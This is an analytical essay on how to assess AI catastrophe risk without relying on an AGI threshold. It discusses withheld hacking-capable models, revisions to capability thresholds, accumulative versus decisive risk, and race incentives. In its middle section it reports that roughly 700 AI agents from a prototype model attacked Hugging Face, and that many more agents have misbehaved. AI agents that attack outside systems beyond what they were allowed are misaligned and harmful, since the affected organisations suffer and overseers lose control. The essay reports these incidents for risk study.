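In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

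Anthropic held back Mythos Preview after assessing its hacking ability and who could misuse it. The company did not have to decide whether the model was AGI. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking, and its policy did not require it to hold the model back, according to a footnote to the system card.

An analyst can describe such a case by splitting the risk into three parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{ability}) \times P(\text{defences fail} \mid \text{misuse})$$

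By April the ability already existed, so the first factor was 1 regardless of any forecast of AI progress. Anthropic could still reduce the second factor by restricting access and the third by helping its partners repair their software.

Anthropic postponed a general release of models this capable until it had the necessary safeguards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor any other developer that it knew of had built them yet. By September, Anthropic was offering one model in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) for that release explains that Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block some hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. A verdict on whether the model was AGI would have been the same for both forms, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to decide which users should get which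 form.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows that an AI system can do harm before its release. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety rule that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

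OpenAI announced the AGI era about seven weeks later. An analyst who assigned no risk to AI until someone declared AGI would have ruled out an event that had already happened.

The incident gave analysts evidence they could use without settling what to call the agents. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change is small and the categories are rough, but it is the right kind of response because it was based on something AI systems had done.

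### What a list of abilities can miss

Companies can revise the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic (2026) records two such changes in its revision log. In April it clarified that the threshold for automated research was about the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

The old wording of the weapons threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" certain groups develop such weapons. Anthropic had admitted in the system card for Mythos Preview that, on a very literal reading, this wording already covered that model and many others, just because they make people more productive.

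Anthropic had a good reason to change its threshold, although changing one after a model has arguably crossed it looks self-serving. A tool can make a weapons team more productive without needing special safeguards, as a spreadsheet does. Anthropic also said in advance that it would probably make the change, and it keeps the old versions of its policy online. But a company with a worse reason could follow the same procedure. Anyone who cites a threshold should therefore record the version and check whether outsiders agree that the company applied it properly.

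Even a precisely defined threshold can be hard to test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic itself had acknowledged in February that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research required more subjective judgement than it would like.

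A list of abilities may also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a direct result of its broader skill with software. If a general improvement can raise many abilities at once, the list will probably miss some of them.

Abilities can also be dangerous in combination. A system that is only fairly good at hacking and manipulating people might stay below the threshold for each, but still do a lot of damage by using both for weeks without supervision. Testers can't examine every combination, since ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

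The best reason to keep some concept of general ability is that analysts can use it to decide when to reassess risk, without treating any particular level as the start of the danger. Anthropic already does something like this. When it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects that report's analysis. The company also spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview's behaviour before giving employees wide access. Early signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities prompted this check, which didn't require knowing in advance which ability would matter.

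Advanced AI could be dangerous even if nobody can say exactly where AGI begins, so the term's vagueness is not a reason to worry less. Regulators can set a clear but somewhat arbitrary threshold on the cautious side, as legislators have done with computing power, instead of waiting until everyone agrees on where the danger begins.

### Risks without a decisive moment

Capability thresholds still direct attention to the moment when AI becomes able to do something new. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe might not have such a moment. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses:

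- **Decisive risk** is the possibility of a sudden, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paperclip maker is the usual example.
- **Accumulative risk** is the possibility that many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society, until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

In a decisive catastrophe, one system gains access to nearly all critical infrastructure and keeps strengthening its own position. In an accumulative one, many systems each do limited damage in a few places, and the effects reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

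Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a hypothetical scenario set in 2035. Fake videos are nearly impossible to detect, criminals break into people's household devices, governments watch everyone, and complex financial products created with AI have made markets less stable. People no longer trust the media or public institutions. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off power on three continents. No system in this scenario has to be AGI. Kasirzadeh notes that a decisive catastrophe doesn't strictly require AGI either, since a narrower system with extremely dangerous abilities could cause one.

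A calculation that starts with the arrival of AGI leaves out this kind of risk. To use invented numbers again, suppose there is a 0.2 chance of a very large shock in any decade, such as a long power failure across a continent. If a healthy society has a 0.01 chance of never recovering from it, the risk is 0.002 per decade. If years of smaller harms raise the chance of never recovering to 0.1, the risk rises tenfold to 0.02, even though shocks are no more common and no new kind of AI has arrived.

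Kasirzadeh's scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical threshold and acknowledges uncertainty about how the feedback loops would interact. Societies also repair damage; for example, companies fix security flaws after an attack, and people become warier of videos once they know that many are fake. Harms accumulate only if they happen faster than they are repaired, so an analyst should try to estimate both rates.

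Better records of incidents would help with risk analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving AI agents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically. A rising count alone wouldn't show growing danger, because companies are also running more agents and may be getting better at noticing incidents. The number of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work would be more informative.

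The decisive and accumulative paths are connected. A country with badly protected power stations is more vulnerable both to a series of small attacks and to being disabled by a single powerful system. Reducing ordinary harms from AI can therefore reduce both kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that people who work on the social harms of AI and those who work on existential risk have more in common than they tend to think.

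### Talk of AGI as a cause of risk

Talk of AGI might itself add to the danger. If people believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, each company or country has a reason to hurry and spend less time on testing.

Suppose a company can delay a model by six months to make it safer. A disaster would destroy all the benefits, and the delay would reduce the chance of one from 10% to 5%. But it would also reduce the company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 30%. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to the company.

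| Value of finishing second | Expected value without the delay | Expected value with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 × (50 + 45) = 85.5 | 0.95 × (30 + 63) = 88.4 |
| 0 | 0.9 × (50 + 0) = 45 | 0.95 × (30 + 0) = 28.5 |

The company should delay if second place is nearly as good as first, and hurry if second place is worthless. The danger is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the company believes about the prize. An analyst who convinces companies that AGI has a single finish line could therefore raise the risk even if the technology stays the same.

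There is good evidence that competition affects safety policies. Anthropic once committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argues in its current policy that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep.

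But this doesn't show that talk of AGI causes the pressure. Companies also compete for customers, and they would probably compete just as hard if nobody had coined the term. To show that the term matters, researchers would need evidence that belief in a finish line changed particular decisions, such as how long a company tested a model.

The evidence on that point is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that dramatic stories about AI narrow the policies that governments consider. In one text they studied, a manifesto, Andreessen treats regulatory overreach as an enemy of progress. But they studied texts, not decisions, so their claim is plausible but untested. The letter in which Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" is more direct evidence, because it shows that beliefs about AGI affected a real negotiation. That negotiation was about who would control OpenAI, though,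 not how fast it should work.

Talk of AGI has also led people to call for restraint, as in OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival and the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its net effect on the race is unknown, so an analyst could include a range of possible effects that contains zero.

Analysts who think their forecasts might encourage a race shouldn't change the numbers to get a better reaction, since other people need honest forecasts to make decisions. They can instead be careful about how they describe what they are forecasting. A statement like "AI will probably be able to do most AI research by 2030, and companies don't yet know how to supervise that work" helps readers prepare, whereas "AGI by 2030" mostly encourages them to try to build it sooner.

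Better descriptions of AI capabilities may not slow companies down. The variety of goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend might make AI development feel less like a race with one winner. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its share sale as a plan to have AI improve AI, together with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. That goal is a specific ability with a written threshold, and companies can race towards it just as they can towards AGI.
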